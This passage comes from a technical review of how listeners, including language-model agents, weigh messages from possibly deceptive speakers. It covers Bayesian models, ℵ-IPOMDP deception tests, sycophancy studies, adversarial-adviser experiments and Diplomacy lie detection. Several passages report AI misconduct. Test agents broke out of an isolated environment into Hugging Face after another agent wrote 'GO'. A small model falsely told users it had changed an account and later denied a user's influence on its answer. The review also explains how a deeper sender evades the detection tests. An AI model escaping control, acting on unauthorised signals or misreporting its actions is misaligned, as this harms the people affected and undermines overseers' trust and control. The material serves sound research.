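| Neutral | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Slanted the agent's way | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Slanted the other way | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

The agent trusts the source slanted its way more than the better, neutral one. It knows that its own reasoning is poor, so it expects that reasoning to have a correlation of at most 0.2 with even a perfect source. It divides the correlation it finds with each source by 0.2 to get its trust in that source, which magnifies small differences. Its reasoning has a correlation of 0.12 with the neutral source and 0.14 with the slanted one, so its trust in them is 0.6 and 0.7.

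An agent with the same bias but better reasoning would avoid the mistake. If the agent had an accuracy of 0.5, its trust in the friendly slanted source would be 0.52, and it would prefer the neutral one. An agent with no bias eventually learns every source's true accuracy, even if its own reasoning is very noisy. But bias shifts the result, and more data won't remove that shift.

If the agent can also see the conservative position on each question, it notices that its own reasoning tends to match that position. Since it considers itself unbiased, it wrongly concludes that the position tends to be true. With an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1, it would estimate the correlation between the conservative position and the truth at 0.5, when the real correlation is zero.

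Some biased agents should notice that the correlations they observe are impossible under their model. But an agent that is also unsure of its own accuracy can more easily explain them by concluding that it reasons better than it thought, so evidence against its model makes it trust its biased reasoning more. For example, an agent with an accuracy of 0.1 and a bias of 0.3 would conclude that its accuracy was at least 0.3.

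The agent can't solve the problem by trusting nothing. Gentzkow and colleagues show that an agent with no standard it considers unbiased could never rule out that a source was perfectly right, perfectly wrong or unrelated to the truth. Hearing from sources on both sides can help, but it may also leave disagreement as large as before or increase it, because the agent judges all the sources by the same biased standard.

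These results come from a mathematical model, and the example works only if the bias is large compared with the agent's accuracy. Psychology research supports the assumption that people overlook their own biases. For an artificial agent, the practical question is whether its sensor errs in the same direction as the speakers it judges. In the tiger game, the listener that learned from its own sensor assumed that the sensor did not.

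### Why a listener can't model a deeper speaker

Wider priors and a better sensor help against a speaker that the listener could have modelled but didn't. In an interactive POMDP, though, there are some speakers a listener can't model, however wide its priors are. A level-2 listener can consider only speakers at levels 0 and 1. A level-3 speaker chooses its messages by simulating a level-2 listener, so a correct model of that speaker would have to contain a model of the listener itself. That inner listener would also need a correct model of the speaker, which would contain another copy of the listener, and so on forever. Interactive POMDPs prevent this regress by limiting the number of nesting levels.

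In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) attribute the limit to the logic of self-reference and say that it affects all recursive models of this kind. If the listener moved up to level 4, the speaker could move up to level 5.

A speaker that reasons more deeply than the listener is dangerous when its aims are opposed to the listener's and it can work out which false model the listener will settle on and what the listener will do as a result. If their aims match, the speaker can use its better model to make itself understood. The listener may also predict a deeper speaker's behaviour correctly if it resembles that of a speaker the listener has modelled.

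### How a deeper sender exploits Bayes' rule

Alon and colleagues demonstrate this with an *ultimatum game*. In each of 12 trials, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver uses the offers as it would use messages, as evidence about who the sender is.

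The receiver is at level 0 and expects one of three simple senders. These senders have no model of the receiver, so Alon and colleagues place them at level −1. One makes random offers. The other two try to keep as much as possible, starting with offers close to zero and raising them when the receiver refuses. One of these two must keep 0.1 for a deal to be worthwhile, and the other must keep 0.5.

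The receiver's best response depends on the sender's type. It should refuse low offers from a sender with a threshold until the offers improve, but accept every offer from a random sender, since refusing can't affect the next one.

A level-1 sender can simulate all of this. It starts with a fairly generous offer, which a threshold sender would rarely make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver still accepts them. Depending on its threshold, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

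The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout. A random sender is equally likely to make any of the 11 possible offers, so a run of eleven offers of 0.1 is exactly as probable as any other particular run of that length. The random sender therefore remains the best of the receiver's three hypotheses. Bayes' rule only compares these hypotheses with each other and doesn't test whether the best one explains the offers well.

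The random type serves the same purpose as the small doubt that Ann and Bob kept. A hypothesis that fits any behaviour protects a listener from false certainty, but if the listener responds generously to behaviour it considers random, a deceiver can benefit by appearing random. A receiver that refused low offers whenever it couldn't interpret them would be harder to exploit.

### Two tests and a threat

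To protect the receiver, Alon and colleagues add tests that ask whether the sender's behaviour fits any of the modelled types at all. They call the result ℵ-IPOMDP, after the Hebrew letter aleph. After each trial, the receiver runs two tests for each type:

1. Does the sequence of actions look typical? If a type acts independently in each trial, the receiver compares how often each action has occurred with how often that type would choose it. If a type's actions depend on what has happened before, the receiver simulates 200 sequences from it and compresses them with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. It then checks whether the observed sequence compresses about as well as the simulated ones. A sequence of repeated low offers compresses much better than a random one.
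2. Is the receiver earning what it should? The receiver simulates the total reward it would have earned from that type by now, and checks whether its actual total lies within a chosen range of the simulated ones.

If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and switches to a fallback policy.

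The reward test shows why this can work where Bayes' rule fails. A receiver that accepts 12 random offers should earn about 6 in total, with a standard deviation of 1.1. If it gets one offer of 0.5 and eleven of 0.1, it earns 1.6, which is four standard deviations too low. That sequence is no less probable than any other, but very few sequences have such a low total.

In the ultimatum game, the receiver's fallback is to refuse every offer from then on, a policy known as a *grim trigger*. This leaves both players with nothing, so it works mainly as a threat. The receiver doesn't understand what the sender is doing, but a sender that can simulate the receiver will foresee the refusals and can avoid them only by exploiting the receiver less. Alon and colleagues note that a warning might be enough if the players could talk, but that this would require a communicative interactive POMDP.

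They simulated games with different settings, assuming that the sender knew how the tests worked. With one pair of settings, the tests reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and make enough good ones to keep the receiver's total plausible.

A smaller gap doesn't always mean the receiver was better off. Without the tests, the receiver earns about 0.1 per trial against the level-1 sender. Against the sender with the lower threshold, most test settings raised this reward and the best roughly doubled it, but some cut it by more than half. The sender with the higher threshold soon triggered the fallback in most cases, and both players then lost. Against this sender, the receiver earned more than 0.1 per trial only with the most lenient settings for both tests.

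### Catching a counter-bluff

Alon and colleagues also tested the method in a zero-sum game, where one player gains what the other loses. Chance picks one of two games at the start, and the row player knows which. In each of 12 trials, the row player picks a row while the column player picks a column. These are the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
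| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose chance has picked game 1, and a simple row player expects the column player to choose at random. The row player picks the top row, which earns it 2 on average, compared with 0.67 for the bottom row. A level-0 column player recognises this, infers that the game is game 1 and picks the middle column, so both get 0.

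A level-1 row player bluffs by picking the bottom row. The column player infers game 2 and picks the left column, expecting to lose nothing, but loses 4. A level-2 column player recognizes the bluff and picks the right column, so the bluffer loses 2 instead. The bluffer has no model of a column player that can detect a bluff, so it attributes these choices to random error and keeps bluffing.

The experimenters added the tests to this level-1 row player. It couldn't use the reward test because the players learned their payoffs only at the end. But the column player kept picking the right column, which a level-0 player would hardly ever do, so the typicality test detected a mismatch. The row player then fell back on *minimax*, choosing the row whose worst outcome is best. In game 1 that is the top row, where the worst outcome is 0. The level-2 player responded with the middle column, and both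 got 0.

Minimax is a safer fallback than the grim trigger because it limits the player's losses even if the opponent doesn't respond to threats. It suits zero-sum games, but it may give up the gains from cooperation in games where both sides can benefit. A listener can similarly fall back on ignoring the speaker and acting on its own observations.

### False alarms and careful impostors

The tests' main weakness is that they often flag innocent senders. Even with the most lenient settings, the chance of a false alarm against a genuinely random sender was only somewhat below one half by the end of the game, and with strict settings it was almost 1. With lenient settings, the receiver's average reward from a random sender fell from 0.5 to about 0.4 per trial. Alon and colleagues themselves call the mechanism overly aggressive.

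Repeated testing contributes to this because the receiver checks after every trial and never readmits a type it has ruled out. If the receiver accepts rewards between the 10th and 90th percentiles, a genuine sender will fail about one check in five by chance. A threat of permanent refusal makes each of these mistakes serious.

When deceivers are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one sender in ten is a deceiver, and the tests catch every deceiver but also accuse 40% of genuine senders. Then 78% of the accused are innocent. The listener should therefore weigh an alarm against the base rate rather than treat it as proof. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a measure of how well the behaviour fits, so that the listener could respond more mildly to a weaker signal.

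An alarm also doesn't identify its cause. A sender may look strange because it reasons more deeply, because it makes more random errors than expected, or because the listener's priors were wrong. As designed, the reward test raises an alarm even when the receiver earns too much, although Alon and colleagues note that it could be made to ignore that case. A sender that reasons more deeply might be generous, or it might be preparing to betray the receiver later.

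Some deceivers will not trigger the tests in time. Alon and colleagues argue that a deceiver must at some point depart from the behaviour it is imitating to gain anything. Tests for this departure protect well against a deceiver that has to profit a little in every trial, but much less against one that needs only a single successful lie, such as Sobel's enemy, whose record looks like a friend's until the stakes are high.

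The inverter at the tiger's doors would also pass a test of its messages, because it says "L" 80% of the time, as a sincere speaker would if the tiger were on the left. A listener that is sure the tiger is on the left could catch the inverter only by checking its own observations. It should expect 40 growls from the right in 100 rounds but would hear about 60, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times if it were right. So the tests should cover everything the listener's model predicts, including the listener's own observations and payoffs as well as the speaker's behaviour.

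Alon and colleagues ran their tests only in simulations of two small games and varied the settings by hand. No setting was best against every sender, and neither game involved messages. The results show that a shallow agent can limit its losses to a deeper one without understanding it, but they don't show how often the tests would raise false alarms in ordinary conversation, where honest speakers vary far more than three types of sender do.

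### Signs of a failed model and what to do

| Sign | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The listener's own observations keep contradicting a belief it is sure of | The model excludes the real kind of speaker | Give inverters and other excluded types a small prior, and recalculate from the whole record |
| The listener becomes almost certain, then almost certain of the opposite, although the state hasn't changed | Two wrong hypotheses fit equally well | Add hypotheses, and put off decisions that can't be reversed |
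| The speaker's messages follow a frequency that no hypothesis predicts | The listener assumed too narrow a range of accuracy | Spread the prior over more values and learn the accuracy |
| Two listeners predict the same messages but disagree about the state | They interpret the messages differently | Check some cases directly, since more messages won't help |
| Every trusted source leans the same way as the listener | The listener's own observations may be biased | Test its sensor on cases with known answers |
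| Confidence rises whatever the speaker says | The listener is using a message twice or double counting | Go back to the joint update and track shared evidence |
| Rewards stay lower than any modelled speaker would explain | The speaker may reason more deeply | Rely on direct observation, lower the stakes, and add a nesting level if that is affordable |
| Alarms go off for speakers known to be honest | The tests are too strict | Widen the limits, and require repeated failures before acting |

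## Testing whether language-model agents weigh messages well

A Bayesian listener's beliefs are numbers that anyone can inspect. An agent built on a large language model usually keeps no such numbers. It reads the conversation so far and writes the next piece of text, so an experimenter has to infer from its answers and actions how it weighed a message. This takes four steps:

1. Fix the prior, the accuracy of the agent's own evidence, and the speaker's accuracy and motive.
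2. Compute the Bayesian answer.
3. Give the agent the same information and record its answer.
4. Change one item at a time and check whether the agent's answer changes as the Bayesian one does.

Take the first worked update again, where the sensor shows R, a speaker who may be inverting its message says "L", and the correct belief in L is 0.22. A wrong answer can suggest what went wrong:

| Agent's belief in L | What the agent may have done |
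|---|---|
| 0.15 | Ignored the message |
| 0.32 | Counted the message twice |
| 0.41 | Taken the speaker's sincerity for granted |
| 0.62 | Ignored its own sensor |
| 0.80 | Ignored its sensor and taken sincerity for granted |

An answer of 0.22 doesn't prove much, because the agent may have guessed. If the experimenter then says that the speaker always answers at random, the belief should return to 0.15. An agent that still answers 0.22 isn't using the speaker's reliability.

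### Following beliefs over many updates

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares three agents that start from the same prior: a language model that updates its own beliefs and chooses its own experiments, a Bayesian calculation that receives exactly the evidence the model collected, and a Bayesian agent that chooses its own experiments. Comparing the model with the Bayesian calculation reveals errors in updating, but an agent with slightly wrong probabilities may still choose well, so the comparison with the Bayesian agent shows how much those errors matter.

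*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured the correlation between changes in language models' beliefs and the changes Bayes' rule requires, in games with hidden information. The models could update in an approximately Bayesian way, but the match got worse over long interactions. A high correlation doesn't show that the updates were the right size, because an agent that always moved its belief half as far as it should would still score 1.

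Experimenters can also look for changes in belief that the agent could have predicted, like those of the pre-screener. This test doesn't require them to compute the Bayesian answer. Suppose an agent without a sensor hears "L" from the speaker above and moves from 0.50 to 0.80 instead of 0.62. When it later learns the truth, its belief will fall from 0.80 to 0.62 on average. Changes in belief that tend to reverse are therefore a sign of overreaction, and changes that tend to continue are a sign that the agent gives its prior too much weight.

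*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this test to models choosing laboratory experiments and found that they overreacted to new data. The study estimated the models' beliefs from their reasoning, which another language model read, and separately from the experiments they proposed. Random errors in these estimates can also make beliefs appear to change and then change back, so some of the apparent overreaction may come from the measurement. The new data were experimental results, so the finding may not apply to messages from a speaker who could be lying.

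### Poor discrimination and a poor threshold

An agent may handle messages badly because it fails to tell good ones from bad ones, or because it yields too readily or too rarely to both. An experimenter who only counts how often an agent gives in to a user who is wrong can't separate these faults, because an agent that never changes its mind gets a perfect score.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate them with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. It assumes that the agent has some degree of conviction that the user is right, and concedes when that conviction passes a threshold. Let *H* be the share of challenges the agent concedes when the user is right, and *F* the share it concedes when the user is wrong. Then

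d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area below it. *Sensitivity*, d′, measures how much more readily the agent concedes to a right user than to a wrong one. *Bias*, c, is the position of the threshold. It is negative for an agent that concedes readily and positive for one that is reluctant.

| Agent | Concedes when the user is right | Concedes when the user is wrong | d′ | c |
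|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compliant | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Discerning | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |

The stubborn agent and the compliant agent are equally good at telling whether a user is right, and differ only in their threshold for accepting what the user says.

An agent with a lower threshold c yields more readily. To judge whether c is too low, the experimenter needs a prior probability that the user is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best value of c under Bayes' rule is ln(odds that the user is wrong)/d′. For the discerning agent, that is 0 if half of all challenges are right, and 1.1 if nine in ten are wrong.

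### Seven models under pressure

Basta and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro), DeepSeek-V3.2, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Mistral's Ministral 3. They screened about 1,860 questions for each model, in law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics, and kept those that the model answered the same way four times. A simulated user then used the same wording to push the model towards a wrong answer when it had been right and towards the right answer when it had been wrong.

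The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand, or named a textbook. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, and the user never said what was in it. These are the results for claimed expertise and for citations:

| Model | Expertise: concedes when user is right / wrong | d′ | Citation: concedes when user is right / wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
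| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 56% / 5% | 1.7 | 70% / 14% | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% / 7% | 1.8 | 67% / 14% | 1.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 88% / 62% | 0.8 | 86% / 74% | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 88% / 66% | 0.7 | 91% / 81% | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 90% / 75% | 0.6 | 86% / 78% | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% / 82% | 0.5 | 93% / 97% | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 97% | unclear | 98% / 96% | unclear |

Llama conceded so often that its d′ is too uncertain to interpret. DeepSeek accepted 92% of valid corrections from self-described experts, but it also accepted 82% of false ones. If half of these challenges were valid, DeepSeek would respond correctly 55% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-6 Luna Pro.

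Luna Pro rejected nearly half of the valid corrections from these users, but that rate wasn't necessarily too high, because it was wrong on only about 11% of the screened questions it answered consistently. If users challenged right and wrong answers equally often, the best c would be about 1.2. Luna Pro's c was 0.73, so on that assumption it conceded slightly too readily.

Compared with plain disagreement, citations made five of the seven models more likely to concede and four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. Citations could have helped, because a listener that recognised the real textbooks could have used them to make that distinction. Stronger wording had little effect, though it led both GPT-6 models to concede less often.

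Basta and colleagues hold that a vigilant agent should give no weight to expertise it can't verify. That is stricter than Bayes' rule requires. If users who claim expertise are right more often than other users, the claim has a likelihood ratio above 1, even though anyone could make it. Conceding a little more to a claimed expert is therefore not an error in itself. The experiment doesn't establish how much more would be correct, because the agent gets no information about how honest its users are.

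Some of an agent's d′ may also come from re-examining its own work rather than from weighing the message. When the user only asked the models to double-check, they still changed wrong answers more often than right ones. Ministral 3 8B changed 33% of its wrong answers and 4% of its right ones, giving a d′ of 1.3, which is higher than under any kind of pressure. The right and wrong answers also came from different questions, which may have differed in difficulty. Finally, the screening removed every question on which a model wavered, and those are the questions where a message should matter most.

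The researchers then told three of the models to change an answer only if a re-check or a checkable argument supported the change. When users claimed expertise, this instruction cut Llama's concessions to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut its concessions to right users from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also conceded less often, and Ministral 3 3B hardly changed. The instruction mostly raised the threshold for conceding. Only Llama got better at telling right users from wrong ones, and part of that gain came from no longer conceding to nearly everyone.

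### A tool's report against a user's word

In the second study, the agents worked in customer support and could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. The user applied similar pressure. Five models never made the change without confirmation in 960 conversations each, and they acted on at least 98% of confirmed requests. One of the five was Llama, which had given in to almost every false challenge in the first study.

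The two smallest models did worse. Ministral 3 3B still made the change in 58 of the 672 unconfirmed conversations that remained after the researchers removed scenarios it failed without any pressure. Of those 58 conversations, 45 included a claim of authority before the change. Ministral 3 8B refused half of the confirmed requests, and in a fifth of the confirmed conversations it told the user it had made the change when it hadn't.

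The task was easier than weighing evidence because the instructions told the agent that the system message was authoritative, so it could succeed without estimating how reliable any source was. We can therefore infer little from the result about how these models would treat a tool that is sometimes wrong. All the scenarios also came from one template.

### Motives in stories and in real advertisements

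The users in these conversations had no stated reason to mislead. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models take such reasons into account. They used models from around 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their results are for an earlier generation of models.

Their first experiment adapted Watson and Morgan's two-player game. Both players estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in pictures, and the second player then sees either the first player's advice or its actual answer, obtained by spying. GPT-4o and Claude moved their estimates further towards a spied answer than towards advice, and further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it. Asking the models to reason in writing first made them move further overall. They then moved more than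 60% of the way in three of four conditions, whereas people in the original game had moved about a third of the way.

The second experiment used the rational model of advice by Oktar and colleagues, with its 16 combinations of adviser and incentive. The researchers asked each language model how much it trusted each adviser, how attractive each incentive was, and how good it thought the recommended product was. They fitted the rational model to the answers about advisers and incentives, then compared its predictions with the answers about the product.

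| Language model | Average correlation with the rational model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 |
| o1 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |

The last three are reasoning models, which OpenAI and DeepSeek trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They did worse than the others. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one. Three smaller models scored between 0.29 and 0.61.

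The third experiment replaced the stories with 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, with brand names removed. The correlations for GPT-4o, Claude and Llama fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised every correlation, but the new range, 0.03 to 0.31, was still far below the results for the stories.

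Wu and colleagues suggest that the other details in a real transcript distract the models. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the rational model fitted the shortest quarter of transcripts better than the longest quarter, and in the other two both correlations were zero apart from rounding error. But the two experiments also differ in ways that would lower the YouTube correlation for any listener. The stories ranged from no incentive to a large one, while every YouTube channel was promoting a sponsor, so the incentives varied less. The researchers also asked each question only once per video but up to 80 times per story, which averages out random error.

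Both experiments test consistency rather than accuracy, so a language model that trusted every swindler completely would still score well if its product ratings followed from that trust.

### Advice from another agent

Messages may also come from other AI agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Under the Influence* quotes the reasoning of one agent that at first rejected unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code. Any agent with access to the board could have written "GO", whether or not anyone had authorised the attack, so the first agent should have given the message a likelihood ratio close to 1.

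The paper tested six models on three kinds of task. The models had to find a safe download among websites that included scams and viruses, choose the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, or choose which of four code changes fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 played an adviser that knew the right answer and offered a short suggestion at every step. In one condition it tried to help, and in the other it argued against the best choice or for the worst one. The models knew only that the suggestions came from an outside adviser.

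| Model | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Benevolent adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 23% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 25% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 47% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 30% | 75% |

These are the shares of tasks solved, averaged over the three kinds of task. Malicious advice lowered success by 41 percentage points on average, and benevolent advice raised it by 20. At these rates, an agent that listened to everyone would gain only if more than two thirds of its advisers were benevolent. A model's success without an adviser was only weakly related to its success with a malicious one, so skill at the tasks gave little protection.

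The experimenters also asked the agents to rate the recommended actions from −1 to 1. Malicious advice averaged −0.47 and benevolent advice +0.54. The paper concludes that the agents could judge the advice but didn't, because they trusted the adviser too readily. That is plausible, but the averages don't show that the agents rated each action correctly. In the website task, benevolent advice averaged only 0.05.

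The samples were small, with ten tasks each for shopping and code and only four for websites. Claude's fall from 75% to zero on the website tasks is a difference of three tasks. The agents also had no information about how common malicious advisers were, so there is no single Bayesian answer to compare them with.

### Doing the calculation outside the model

The paper's remedy has a language model make the judgements and a program do the arithmetic. In separate contexts, the model decides what it would do without advice and rates the recommended action. The program then uses the Bayesian rule described earlier to turn the rating into an estimate of the adviser's benevolence, and follows the advice if this estimate is higher than τ, a number that represents the agent's own ability.

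The choice of τ determines what the method does. In the shopping and code tasks, the agent makes only one decision, and the benevolence estimate starts at 0.5. A rating of *v* raises the estimate by v²/4 if it is positive and lowers it by the same amount if it is negative. The estimate therefore always lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If τ is 0.2, the program always follows the advice, and if τ is 0.8, it never does. The averages for these two tasks show the effect:

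| Setting | Success with a malicious adviser | Success with a benevolent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 31% | 95% |
| τ = 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
| τ = 0.5 | 57% | 97% |
| τ = the model's own success rate | 65% | 78% |
| τ = 0.8 | 67% | 69% |

The main experiment set τ to the model's own success rate. Across all three kinds of task, this raised success with a malicious adviser from 31% to 67%, but lowered it with a benevolent one from 91% to 74%. The models solved 71% of tasks without any adviser, so ignoring advice provided much of the protection. Setting τ to 0.5 made better use of the ratings in two of the three kinds of task, because the program then followed any advice with a positive rating. But in the website task, success with a benevolent adviser fell to 33% because the models rated even good links poorly.

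A simpler remedy was to warn the agent that the advice might be manipulative. This raised success with malicious advisers by 18 points but lowered it with benevolent ones by 16. The warning worked better than the Bayesian method in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The models were worse at recognising bad moves there, and the Bayesian calculation is limited by the quality of their ratings.

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) stores the agent's belief outside the language model. When the agent hears a statement, the model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the text supports one side of a question. A Bayesian rule then updates the stored belief, and the model puts the result into words when the agent speaks. This lets anyone inspect how each statement changed the belief. But the rating measures how strongly the text supports a claim, not how likely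 this speaker would be to make the statement if the claim were false. If the rule doesn't correct for the difference, a well-argued lie will count as strong evidence.

### Detecting deceptive offers in Diplomacy

A speaker's possible gain is another quantity that a program can calculate separately. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, did this for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. They used the value function of CICERO, an AI system that plays Diplomacy at a human level. The function estimates how well each player will do after any combination of moves. For each proposal, their method calculates three quantities:

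- Bait: how much the listener would gain by following the proposal if the speaker kept its promise.
- Switch: how much worse off the listener would be if it followed the proposal and the speaker broke its promise.
- Edge: how much a speaker that planned to break its promise would gain if the listener followed the proposal.

Suppose Austria proposes a joint attack to Italy. If Austria keeps its word, Italy's prospects are worth 6 with the attack and 5 without it, so the bait is 1. If Italy attacks and Austria betrays it, Italy's prospects fall to 3, so the switch is 3. If Austria betrays Italy, and Italy's attack raises Austria's prospects from 4 to 6, the edge is 2. A classifier combines these numbers with the wording of the message. It was trained on messages that players had labelled as true or false.

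On 1,000 test messages, 80 of them lies, the classifier caught 19 lies and flagged one true message. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of roughly 200, though this estimate depends on a single false alarm. The absence of a flag lowered the chance of a lie only from 8% to 6%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that saw the board and CICERO's predicted moves, caught about 44 lies but flagged 412 true messages. Its flags had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, about the same as a person's impression that someone is lying. In signal-detection terms, d′ was about 2.3 for the classifier and 0.3 for Llama. A current language model might do much better than Llama 3.1 8B, so the comparison doesn't show that language models need a value function.

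In a second set of games, between people and CICERO, human reviewers confirmed 73% of the classifier's flags. The method can only assess explicit proposals, and 41 of the 61 lies it missed in the first test contained none that the program could extract. The one true message it flagged in that test came from a player who kept his word despite having a motive to lie, since he could have gained by betraying his partner.

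*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* measures deception by how far a speaker's messages shift a modelled listener's belief. If a seller says that a water-damaged house has no water damage, the naive listener described earlier would raise its belief in the false answer from 0.5 to 0.9. The measure needs no access to the seller's intentions, so it doesn't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. The result also depends on the listener. If the seller talked only about the garden, the naive listener's belief about water damage wouldn't change, but a listener that took the seller's avoidance of the subject into account would assign a higher probability to damage.

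### Bayesian answers and Bayesian reasoning

A language model can give the right probabilities without reaching them by Bayesian reasoning. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats language-model agents "as if Bayesian", interpreting the probabilities a model gives to different descriptions of its opponent as the model's beliefs. This can be enough to predict how the agent will play. But the paper has to assume that the agent never gives zero probability to something that can happen, and a misspecified listener violates this condition. The evidence it cites for approximately Bayesian behaviour also comes from repeated situations that don't change, unlike those in which a speaker builds trust in order to betray it later.

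The results of Wu and colleagues fit both readings. GPT-4o's judgements in the stories correlated at 0.91 with the rational model and 0.94 with people's judgements. It could have produced these correlations by imitating how people write about paid advice, without representing the adviser's choice. Imitation of familiar stories would also explain the poor results on real advertisements, but a Bayesian reasoner that overlooked the relevant facts in a long transcript would do badly too.

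Better tests use cases in which imitation or a rule of thumb gives a different answer from Bayes' rule. The experiment with shared payoffs did this for people. An experimenter could also have a second speaker repeat the agent's own earlier claim to it with no new evidence, which shouldn't change the agent's belief. An agent that passed many such tests would be safer to treat as Bayesian in similar situations, whatever it computes internally.

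Asking the agent to explain itself is less useful. Basta and colleagues asked their models whether the user's message had changed their answer. When Ministral 3 8B abandoned a correct answer after a user offered only assertions, it denied the user's influence 31% of the time, although nothing else had prompted it to reconsider. This figure is uncertain because the human coders who checked a sample of the explanations often disagreed about what counted as a denial.
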